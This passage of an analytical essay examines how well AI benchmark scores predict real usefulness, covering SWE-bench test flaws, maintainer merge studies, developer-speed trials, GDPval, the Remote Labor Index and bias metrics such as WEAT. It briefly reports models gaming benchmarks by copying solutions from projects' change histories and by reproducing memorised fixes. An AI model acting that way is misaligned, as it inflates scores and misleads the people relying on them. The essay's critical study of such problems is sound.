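A weak test can let a wrong patch pass. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests, and checked by hand whenever a model's patch and the human fix behaved differently on them. One task was to make a plotting library handle missing data in two variables, x and y. The original test covered only the case in which both values were missing, so it passed a patch that produced an error when only one was missing. On 26 Verified tasks with weak tests, 15.7% of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. They also repaired the program that reads the test results. Across Verified and the 300-task subset, they found 345 wrong patches that had counted as correct, and the corrections changed the rank of about a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

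A test can also be too strict and reject a correct patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave this as one of two reasons for dropping the benchmark, which OpenAI had created. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test called a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue did not request. For example, one human fix had resolved three separate issues and its tests covered all three, but the model was given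 only one.

About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. A model that always wrote a correct patch but could not guess or remember hidden details might therefore score only about 84%. Near that level, a higher score is poor evidence of better programming.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django, a web framework, had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific details of the problem statement for some tasks. Such memorization is a form of Messick's construct-irrelevant variance, and it will raise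 the score on every run.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice less than five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final check flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and teams of five engineers flagged 249. Some tasks had tests that were too strict or too weak, and others had prompts that omitted requirements or misled the model.

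Models can still pass some of the tasks counted as "broken". In the pipeline's count, weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, which leaves about 23% with faults that could make a correct patch fail. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless scored 89.9% in Anthropic's own tests, so it must have passed more than half of that 23% even if it solved every other task. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, which is a useful skill, or it may have had access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

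*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would make the scores more trustworthy as measures of passing tests, but it would not show whether a passing patch is good enough to use.

### What maintainers would merge

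In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether project maintainers would merge patches that pass the benchmark. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any objection.

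Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so some rejections are weak evidence about a patch's quality. METR estimated this noise by mixing in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

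Even after the adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR summarizes the result as roughly half of the patches that passed the tests not being mergeable. Its figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 57% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted patches for about 22%, or 33% after the adjustment. The shortfall is therefore about three-fifths of the passing patches before the adjustment and closer to two-fifths than half after it.

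The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The level claim fails throughout this range.

Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the original problem. Test scores also did not reflect some differences between models. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude Opus 4 but had substantially more trouble with code quality. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing patches rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality. Across all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

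METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. A human developer usually gets comments from the maintainer and revises the patch, while the models had one attempt. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model dated from September 2025, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The result shows that a benchmark score overstates how often a patch is ready to merge at the first attempt, but it does not show how much more work the rejected patches needed, which may have been only a few minutes for some.

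More recent evidence comes from companies with products to sell. Open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria for the tasks in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, about half its score on Pro, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because Cognition made the tasks deliberately difficult and the score is a weighted total of criteria instead of a share of tasks. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best agent succeeded in 38.8% of attempts on private company code, but there were only ten tasks.

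A patch can also make later work on the code harder. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from a project and had an AI agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed all the tests of existing behaviour, then had an agent attempt the benchmark's original issue twice, once with the rewritten code and once with the human code. The agent solved fewer issues with agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the open model GLM 4.7 on Pro.

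Across all the models and benchmarks, the choice of starting code changed the outcome 454 times, and the human code was the better start in 64% of these cases. Standard measures of code complexity did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of it were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. This is evidence that two pieces of code can pass the same tests but differ in usefulness. However, the later work was done by AI agents, not people, and the models are from 2025 or early 2026.

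### A natural experiment with Claude Fable 5

Even if benchmark scores overstate every model's usefulness, they could still show which upgrade is worth having. An interruption in access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 created an opportunity to test this. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and three days later a US government export control directive cut off all customers' access until 1 July. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on Pro, compared with Fable 5's 80.0%.

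*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Their switch between models was visible because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line to each change naming the model. Fable 5 appeared in 82.3% of these developers' pull requests before the model was suspended, 0.9% during the suspension, and 26.9% afterwards. The outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

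A simple comparison of merge rates before and during the suspension would mix the effect of the model with everything else that changed in June, such as holidays or a slow week for software generally. Difference-in-differences removes such shared changes by subtracting the change in a group that the event did not affect. Hua used 8,908 developers who worked with Opus 4.8 and never with Fable 5. Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

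| | Fable 5 available | Fable 5 suspended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
| Opus 4.8 users | 93% | 92% | 1 point |
| Estimated effect of access | | | 2 − 1 = 1 point |

The method assumes that without the suspension, both groups' merge rates would have changed by the same amount. The groups need not have the same merge rate to begin with. Hua's statistical model applies the same idea to individual pull requests:

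merged (1 or 0) = developer's usual rate + effect of the day + effect of the phase, for Fable 5 users only + error

The return of Fable 5 makes the design stronger than a single before-and-after comparison. Something other than the model could produce a false result only if it affected Fable 5 users alone, began in mid-June and ended at the start of July. Hua compared the suspension with the periods of access before and after it, and averaged the two differences.

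Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the result is compatible with no effect. Hua also ran a placebo test, comparing the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5's release. Nobody had the model in either period, so the estimate should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. Chance could explain this, but a placebo estimate farther from zero than the main estimate suggests that the design cannot reliably detect an effect of one or two points.

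The 1.4 points are the estimated effect of having access to Fable 5, not of using it. Fable 5's share of pull requests was about 54 points higher on average in the two periods with access than during the suspension. Dividing the 1.4 points by 0.54 gives an effect of about 2.7 points for each pull request that used it (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

The estimate of 2.7 points is close to the gain one would expect from the benchmark scores. Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of the tasks on Pro and Fable 5 failed 20.0%, so failures fell by about a third. During the suspension, about 8% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests did not merge within a week. If a third of those had succeeded with the better model, the merge rate would have risen by about 2.9 points. Because the interval includes both 2.9 and zero, the suspension alone provides little evidence for or against the gain claim.

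### Five ordinary upgrades

Hua's data on ordinary upgrades are more precise. Hua pooled five upgrades and compared 1,208 developers' pull requests in the week before and the week after they moved to a newer Claude model. The pooled result excludes the upgrade from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 because too few of the developers who switched had contributed to other people's projects.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | Change in merge rate (95% interval) |
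|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 points | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | 5.1 | +1.8 (−0.6 to +4.3) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| Five upgrades pooled | | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

Using Hua's weights for the five upgrades, the new models cut benchmark failures by about 27% on average. Before the upgrades, about 5% of the developers' pull requests had not merged, so the same percentage cut in unmerged pull requests would have raised the merge rate by about 1.4 percentage points. The upper end of the interval is 0.2 points, which is evidence against a gain that large.

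However, this part of the study is observational. Developers chose when to switch, and the share of pull requests in their own projects rose from 64.3% to 74.5% after they did. When Hua subtracted the change among developers who had not switched, the estimate was −1.1 points, with a wider interval (−3.1 to +0.9). Giving each developer equal weight in that comparison changed the estimate to 0.0, and its interval (−2.5 to +2.5) no longer rules out a rise of 1.4 points.

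Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Pull request descriptions did not become longer after the upgrades, and the share of new features did not clearly rise, so there is no sign that people gave the new models harder work. If Hua is right, the benchmark could correctly identify which model solves harder problems, yet developers would gain little until they changed what they delegated. Hua also suspects that the benchmark represents real work poorly, and the merge data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

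### A criterion with little room to rise

Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no better than the test it is used to validate, and their warning applies to merge rates. The developers in Hua's upgrade analysis already merged about 95% of their pull requests before they switched models, and 84% of the developers had merged every one. A developer with a perfect record cannot improve it, however good the new model is. This ceiling effect shrinks the possible difference in merge rates between models and makes a useful upgrade look like a useless one.

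Hua also checked who merged the changes in a sample of 2,019 pull requests. In 95% of them, the author's own account merged the change, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it was under half an hour. Hua could not tell whether a person or a script had done the merging. For most of this sample, then, a merge means that the developer considered the work finished, with no independent judgement of its quality. METR's maintainers, by contrast, were reviewing other people's code, and they accepted only 68% of patches that had already been accepted into their projects.

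Merge rates also don't measure the work a developer does before merging. Suppose the weaker model's draft needs 40 minutes of repairs and the stronger model's draft needs 10. If the developer repairs and merges both, each model has a merge rate of 100%, even though the stronger model saved the developer 30 minutes.

Hua therefore checked outcomes with more room to change. Before the upgrades, about 77% of pull requests merged within an hour, and this share did not change. Nor did the share that failed an automatic check (+0.3 points, interval −1.4 to +2.0). The number of merged pull requests per developer, which has no upper limit, rose by 2.4% a week compared with developers who did not switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). These results make it less likely that the ceiling alone hid a large benefit, but none of them measures time saved or the difficulty of the work. The data also come from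 an unusual part of developers' work, since only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description.

Merge rates are even less suitable for ranking models directly. When Hua pooled all pull requests from seven days in July and August, 91.7% of those that named Opus 4.8 had merged, compared with 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. A leaderboard based on merges would have ranked the weaker model first. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. Much of the variation in merging comes from developers' different habits, so a pooled comparison mostly reflects which developers chose each model.

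### Trials of developer speed

Completion time is a more sensitive outcome than whether code is merged, but measuring its change requires an experiment. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). According to METR, leading models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. It would have been hard to predict from those scores that experts working in code they knew well might lose time.

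The result of METR's first trial is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took part again, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4% (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, which removed the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models materially speed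 up developers.

The reversal is consistent with the claim that benchmark gains reflect gains in usefulness, since models improved greatly on benchmarks between the two trials. The support is weak, though, because both trials compare AI with no AI rather than older models with newer ones. The tools around the models also changed, and developers had more practice with them by the second trial.

Other evidence also suggests that people get more done with stronger models. Hua cites two studies. In one, an experiment with assigned consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of model progress cut the time needed by about 8%. In the other, contributions to open-source Python packages rose after an upgrade to GitHub's Copilot assistant in June 2022. The largest figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of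 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but agents may write longer code for the same result. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Anthropic's figure and Hua's result conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different changes. Anthropic's figure compares heavy use of agents with a period mostly before such agents existed, while Hua compares one good model with the next, a few months apart. Hua's interval allows an average increase of up to 10% in merged pull requests per upgrade. At that rate, five consecutive upgrades, as in the Opus series from 4.5 to 5.5, would compound to about 60%, so a study of single upgrades could fail to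 detect each increase even if the total were large. Hua's central estimate of 2.4% per upgrade, however, would compound to only about 13%.

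## Benchmarks made of paid professional work

Most professions have no public record like GitHub's of which work was accepted. To test models on price quotes, floor plans or legal memos, researchers have instead tried to make benchmarks valid by building them from professional work. Two such benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, appeared in autumn 2025, and their results differed widely on how much paid work AI could do.

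### Two ways to turn work into a test

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, the team chose the occupations that earn the most in total and work mostly on computers. Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, any files needed and the professional's finished product. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices.

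The model receives the request and files and has one attempt. An expert from the same occupation then compares its work with the professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, and its launch results are based on those.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that freelancers had already done. The researchers started from the job categories on the freelancing website Upwork and dropped work that needs physical labour, contact with the client or a team. They bought old projects from 358 freelancers, paying an average of $41 per project. After screening, they had 240 projects, including some from other sources. One example is a set of product animations for earbuds. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost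 $200.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three raters judge whether its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that a majority of the raters pass.

The Remote Labor Index is arguably more realistic than GDPval, because clients had paid for most of its projects, whereas professionals wrote GDPval's tasks for the test. GDPval's grading is more thorough, since its experts spent over an hour on each comparison, while the index's raters averaged 11 minutes on projects that had taken freelancers an average of 29 hours.

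The index's raters nevertheless agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts. The higher figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every project failed when the index launched. Two raters who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 0.025² + 0.975², or 95%, of the time.

### Results since launch

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
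| October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Latest | 86.0% on public tasks (Grok 4.6) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The February figures are from Brand and Burnham, and the July figure is from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI. Anthropic reported the 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), along with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, 41.3% has a standard error of about 3 points, so Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance. At launch, Manus led by only one project, with six completed to five for each of the next two agents.

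The latest GDPval score comes from Mercor, a company that sells evaluation and training data to AI developers. Mercor runs the test itself, so its scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's.

Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from changes in how the agents work rather than from better models. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5. It had also added a second agent that criticises the work until the first one has fixed it. These changes probably bring the test closer to how a business would use an agent.

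High scores can also be expensive to achieve. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reports that the model performs well only at its high-effort setting, which is very expensive to run. The automation rate does not include this cost, which would matter to a client with a $200 job.

### What the percentages mean

Neither score is the share of work that AI can do. If two equally good professionals competed on GDPval and tied in a share t of comparisons, each would win half of the rest, so each would score

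(1 − t) ÷ 2 + t = (1 + t) ÷ 2

GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with human professionals and tied 14%, for a combined score of 74%. A model that matched the professionals would score 57% with the same share of ties. Graders preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the professional's (60% to 26%), but the score does not mean that the model completed 74% of the tasks.

Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons at launch, and Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how bad the losing work was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the second expert thought the model's version was better. If these ratings are typical, only about 18% of everything GPT-5 produced was unfit for use, although its score was 39%.

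The Remote Labor Index's percentage is also hard to interpret, because nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would match the first. The figure also changes when projects are weighted by price. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch, but these were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Neither this percentage nor GDPval's score can be read as the share of a model's work that people could use, and GDPval's score could even understate that share.

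### Different levels, similar trends

Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and models receive all the information they need. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D work, which has been harder for language models. Brand and Burnham also point to the longer time its projects take people. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on the index's projects that had taken freelancers longer, so the kind of work is a better explanation than its length.

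Two tests of different difficulty can respond to the same progress. Suppose a model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the difficulty of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

With a difficulty of 0 for one test and 4 for the other, the scores would be:

| Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

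Both tests put the three models in the same order, but the first improvement adds 38 points to the easier test and 10 to the harder one, and the second does the reverse. Someone who followed only the easier test would think progress had nearly stopped just as the harder work was becoming possible. A ten-point rise therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability, let alone in benefit to users, which is a problem for the gain claim.

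The real results broadly fit this pattern. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, sets tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law among folders of irrelevant files. Its best score was 30% in February, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later listed 75.5% on a revised version. In all three series, newer models score much higher than older ones, but this is weak evidence for the order claim because buyers usually choose among current models.

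Mercor's GDPval results show how fragile that choice can be. Mercor tested five models on the public tasks and on an extended version that adds tasks it keeps private. Fable 5 came last on the public tasks, with 78.6%, and first on the extended version, with 65.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.5% on the public tasks and 58.9% on the extended version. Fable 5 also beat Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index, 15.8% to 8.3%, so the public GDPval tasks are the exception. Developers may have tuned some models to tasks like the public ones, or the added tasks may suit Fable 5 better. The other four models were within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks, where a score near 85% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so their order there means little.

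An attempt to automate the Remote Labor Index's grading shows even more clearly that a grader can inflate pass rates and still rank models much as people do. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its pass rate matched the human raters' on four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human raters passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human raters passed 8.3%. Its ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking.

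In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An AI judge can miss this because noticing it requires opening the 3D model in design software, which AI agents still do poorly.

### How much work the tests cover

Content validity depends on how well the tasks represent the work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. GDPval covered more fields and skills than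 almost any other benchmark.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, applies a similar method to 29 benchmarks. It counts an O*NET task as covered if at least five benchmark items match it. Only 208 of 923 occupations have any covered tasks. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, so those 208 occupations have on average between four and five covered tasks each, out of about 20. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks represent lawyers' tasks well but include hardly any of the tasks done by legal secretaries and court clerks.

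Mercor has a commercial interest in this result, because it could sell a product to fill any gap on the map. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced $750 million in new investment in the company, partly to expand its evaluations. The method also tends to make the gaps look larger, because Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved and limited the number per field. Mercor itself warns that an incomplete list lowers the estimate. Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, found a similar imbalance, so the general pattern is more credible than the exact figures.

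The O*NET database is incomplete too. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, describes a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no match in the database. A benchmark that covers every task in O*NET could therefore still miss part of a job.

Low coverage is especially misleading when researchers report a score for a whole occupation. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three models averaged 0.97 out of 1 on questions about the work of operations research analysts, but the questions covered only two of the occupation's 13 relevant work activities, a clear case of Messick's construct underrepresentation.

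*OccuBench* (2026) covers a wider range of work by having language models simulate workplaces in 100 job scenarios, including ones where a live test would be dangerous, such as nuclear safety. It excludes tasks that models always or never solved and keeps the hardest solvable version of each remaining task, so the average score partly reflects this selection. *JobBench* (2026) questions whether tasks should be chosen by economic value at all. Its 130 tasks, drawn from 35 occupations, represent work that people in those jobs said they wanted to hand over. A model could do well on GDPval by automating the parts of a job that workers would rather keep, so the two benchmarks define usefulness differently.

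### Instructions, colleagues and responsibility

A benchmark can cover the right subjects and still leave out what makes the work hard. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private software or conversations with other people, and its requests are unusually clear. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The Remote Labor Index also gives agents a complete brief and no chance to ask the client questions, although this is more natural for freelance work than for an office job.

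Tests in a real workplace suggest that these omissions matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the organisation's standard for employees.

Responsibility for errors is missing as well. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a job takes if a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

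expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

A professional needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check the model's work, while GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to do the task. If the professional tries GPT-5 first and redoes the task when the output falls short, a win rate of 39% gives an expected time of 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, whose win rate is 12.5%, the job would take 15% longer than working without a model. The break-even win rate is about 28%, so a rise from 10% to 20% would not help professionals, who would still be faster working alone. Above 28%, each additional percentage point saves about four minutes.

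The formula assumes that the professional catches every bad result. It gives an average saving of $54 per task with GPT-5. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing products as catastrophic, for example because they recommended fraud. These catastrophic products make up nearly 2% of all its work. If the professional missed one in ten of them, an average loss of $30,000 per missed mistake would cancel the saving. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the costs of such mistakes. An employer needs to know how often a model makes serious mistakes that are hard to notice, and two models with the same win rate could differ greatly in this.

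### Scores and the economy

Almost no studies link these scores to business results or employment. Brand and Burnham expect progress on the benchmarks to go together with real usefulness, mainly by letting workers delegate separate tasks, but this is their judgement rather than a measured relation. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

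In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 junior accountants complete simplified versions of tasks from one of Mercor's benchmarks. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right in under ten minutes each. Yet Barton notes that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to US productivity growth. The accountants' low score is also a reason to doubt that the test resembles their job, since few firms would keep accountants who got most of their work wrong. In a firm, colleagues review an accountant's work and the accountant corrects it.

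National productivity statistics are very insensitive to gains from AI, so weak figures do not show that the benchmarks are invalid. If AI halved the time needed for tasks that make up 10% of working hours, and a fifth of workers used it for them, the total saving would be 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1% of working hours. That would be hard to detect if it were spread over several years.

Employment data have similar limits. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that existing federal sources cannot yet show whether AI is changing the US labour market. Surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, and do not link the answers to outcomes for their workers. Researchers therefore cannot tell which firms upgraded to a better-scoring model and which kept the old one, so they cannot test whether a better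 score brings a gain at work. A field trial within a company could test this by recording the hours spent, corrections made and complaints received with each model.

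## Tests of social bias and the unfair treatment they are meant to predict

A fairness metric needs the same kind of evidence as an accuracy metric. The construct is a system's tendency to treat people unfairly because of characteristics such as gender, race or religion. The external criterion is actual unfair treatment, such as when a program that screens job applications rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Most research on whether fairness metrics predict such treatment concerns gender and occupation, and much of it began with a test published in 2016.

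### The Word Embedding Association Test

Many language programs represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. These numbers define a direction in space, and words used in similar contexts have similar directions. Researchers measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.

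Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study people's automatic associations. WEAT needs two lists of target words, such as typically male and typically female jobs, and two lists of attribute words, such as male and female pronouns. For each target word, it computes

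s = average similarity to the male words − average similarity to the female words

It then compares the two lists of jobs:

effect size = (average s of the male jobs − average s of the female jobs) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the jobs

Here is an example with invented similarities:

| Job | Similarity to "he", "him" | Similarity to "she", "her" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
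| Mechanic | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Nurse | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Librarian | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The male jobs average 0.125 and the female jobs −0.065, a difference of 0.19. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.124, so the effect size is 1.53, out of a maximum of 2.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, the effect size measures how cleanly the associations separate the two lists of jobs, regardless of how strong the associations are. If someone altered the embeddings so that every s shrank to a tenth of its value, the standard deviation would shrink equally and the effect size would still be 1.53. However, a program that uses the embeddings may well respond to the strength of the associations.

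WEAT is an intrinsic metric, which researchers compute from a model's internal numbers. An extrinsic metric measures how a system behaves in a task, usually as a gap in performance between groups. The gap may be in recall, the share of real cases the system finds, or in precision, the share of the cases it flags that are real. For example, WinoBias tests coreference resolution, which is working out whom a word refers to. One of its sentences is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and another replaces "he" with "she". A fair system should link the pronoun to the physician equally often in both.

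### WEAT and bias in applications

Researchers began altering embeddings to lower their WEAT scores, assuming that this would make programs built on them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier research that had confirmed this assumption, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

The researchers made word embeddings with word2vec and fastText, deliberately making some more biased and others less biased. They did this either by removing up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that supported or contradicted stereotypes, or by moving the finished word vectors closer together or farther apart. They used each set of embeddings to build systems for coreference in English or hate speech detection in English or Spanish. The English tests and one Spanish test concerned gender, and another Spanish test concerned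 migrants. Across hundreds of trained models, they checked whether a higher WEAT score went with a larger gap in precision or recall.

No task showed a positive correlation across all conditions. The clearest was a moderate correlation for coreference with word2vec, which disappeared with fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT and the recall gap were positively correlated when the researchers moved the vectors, but negatively correlated when they edited the training text. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation for gender, and the only one for migrants came from a narrow subset of the data and was probably noise.

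The embeddings also affected applications in ways that would be hard to predict from a single score. With unaltered fastText embeddings, the English hate speech detector's precision was 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women. With unaltered word2vec embeddings, it was 4 points lower for abuse aimed at men. The direction of the precision gap therefore depended on the embedding method, but the recall gap was the same for both.

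Katô and Miyao (2024) objected, in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, that the two kinds of metric had often measured different biases. One of the standard WEAT word lists compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias concerns jobs. Both involve gender, but an embedding could associate men with algebra without associating them with medicine. Katô and Miyao therefore took the words for WEAT from the data of each application test. They repeated the experiment on 45 sets of embeddings per condition and got these correlations:

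| Application test | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
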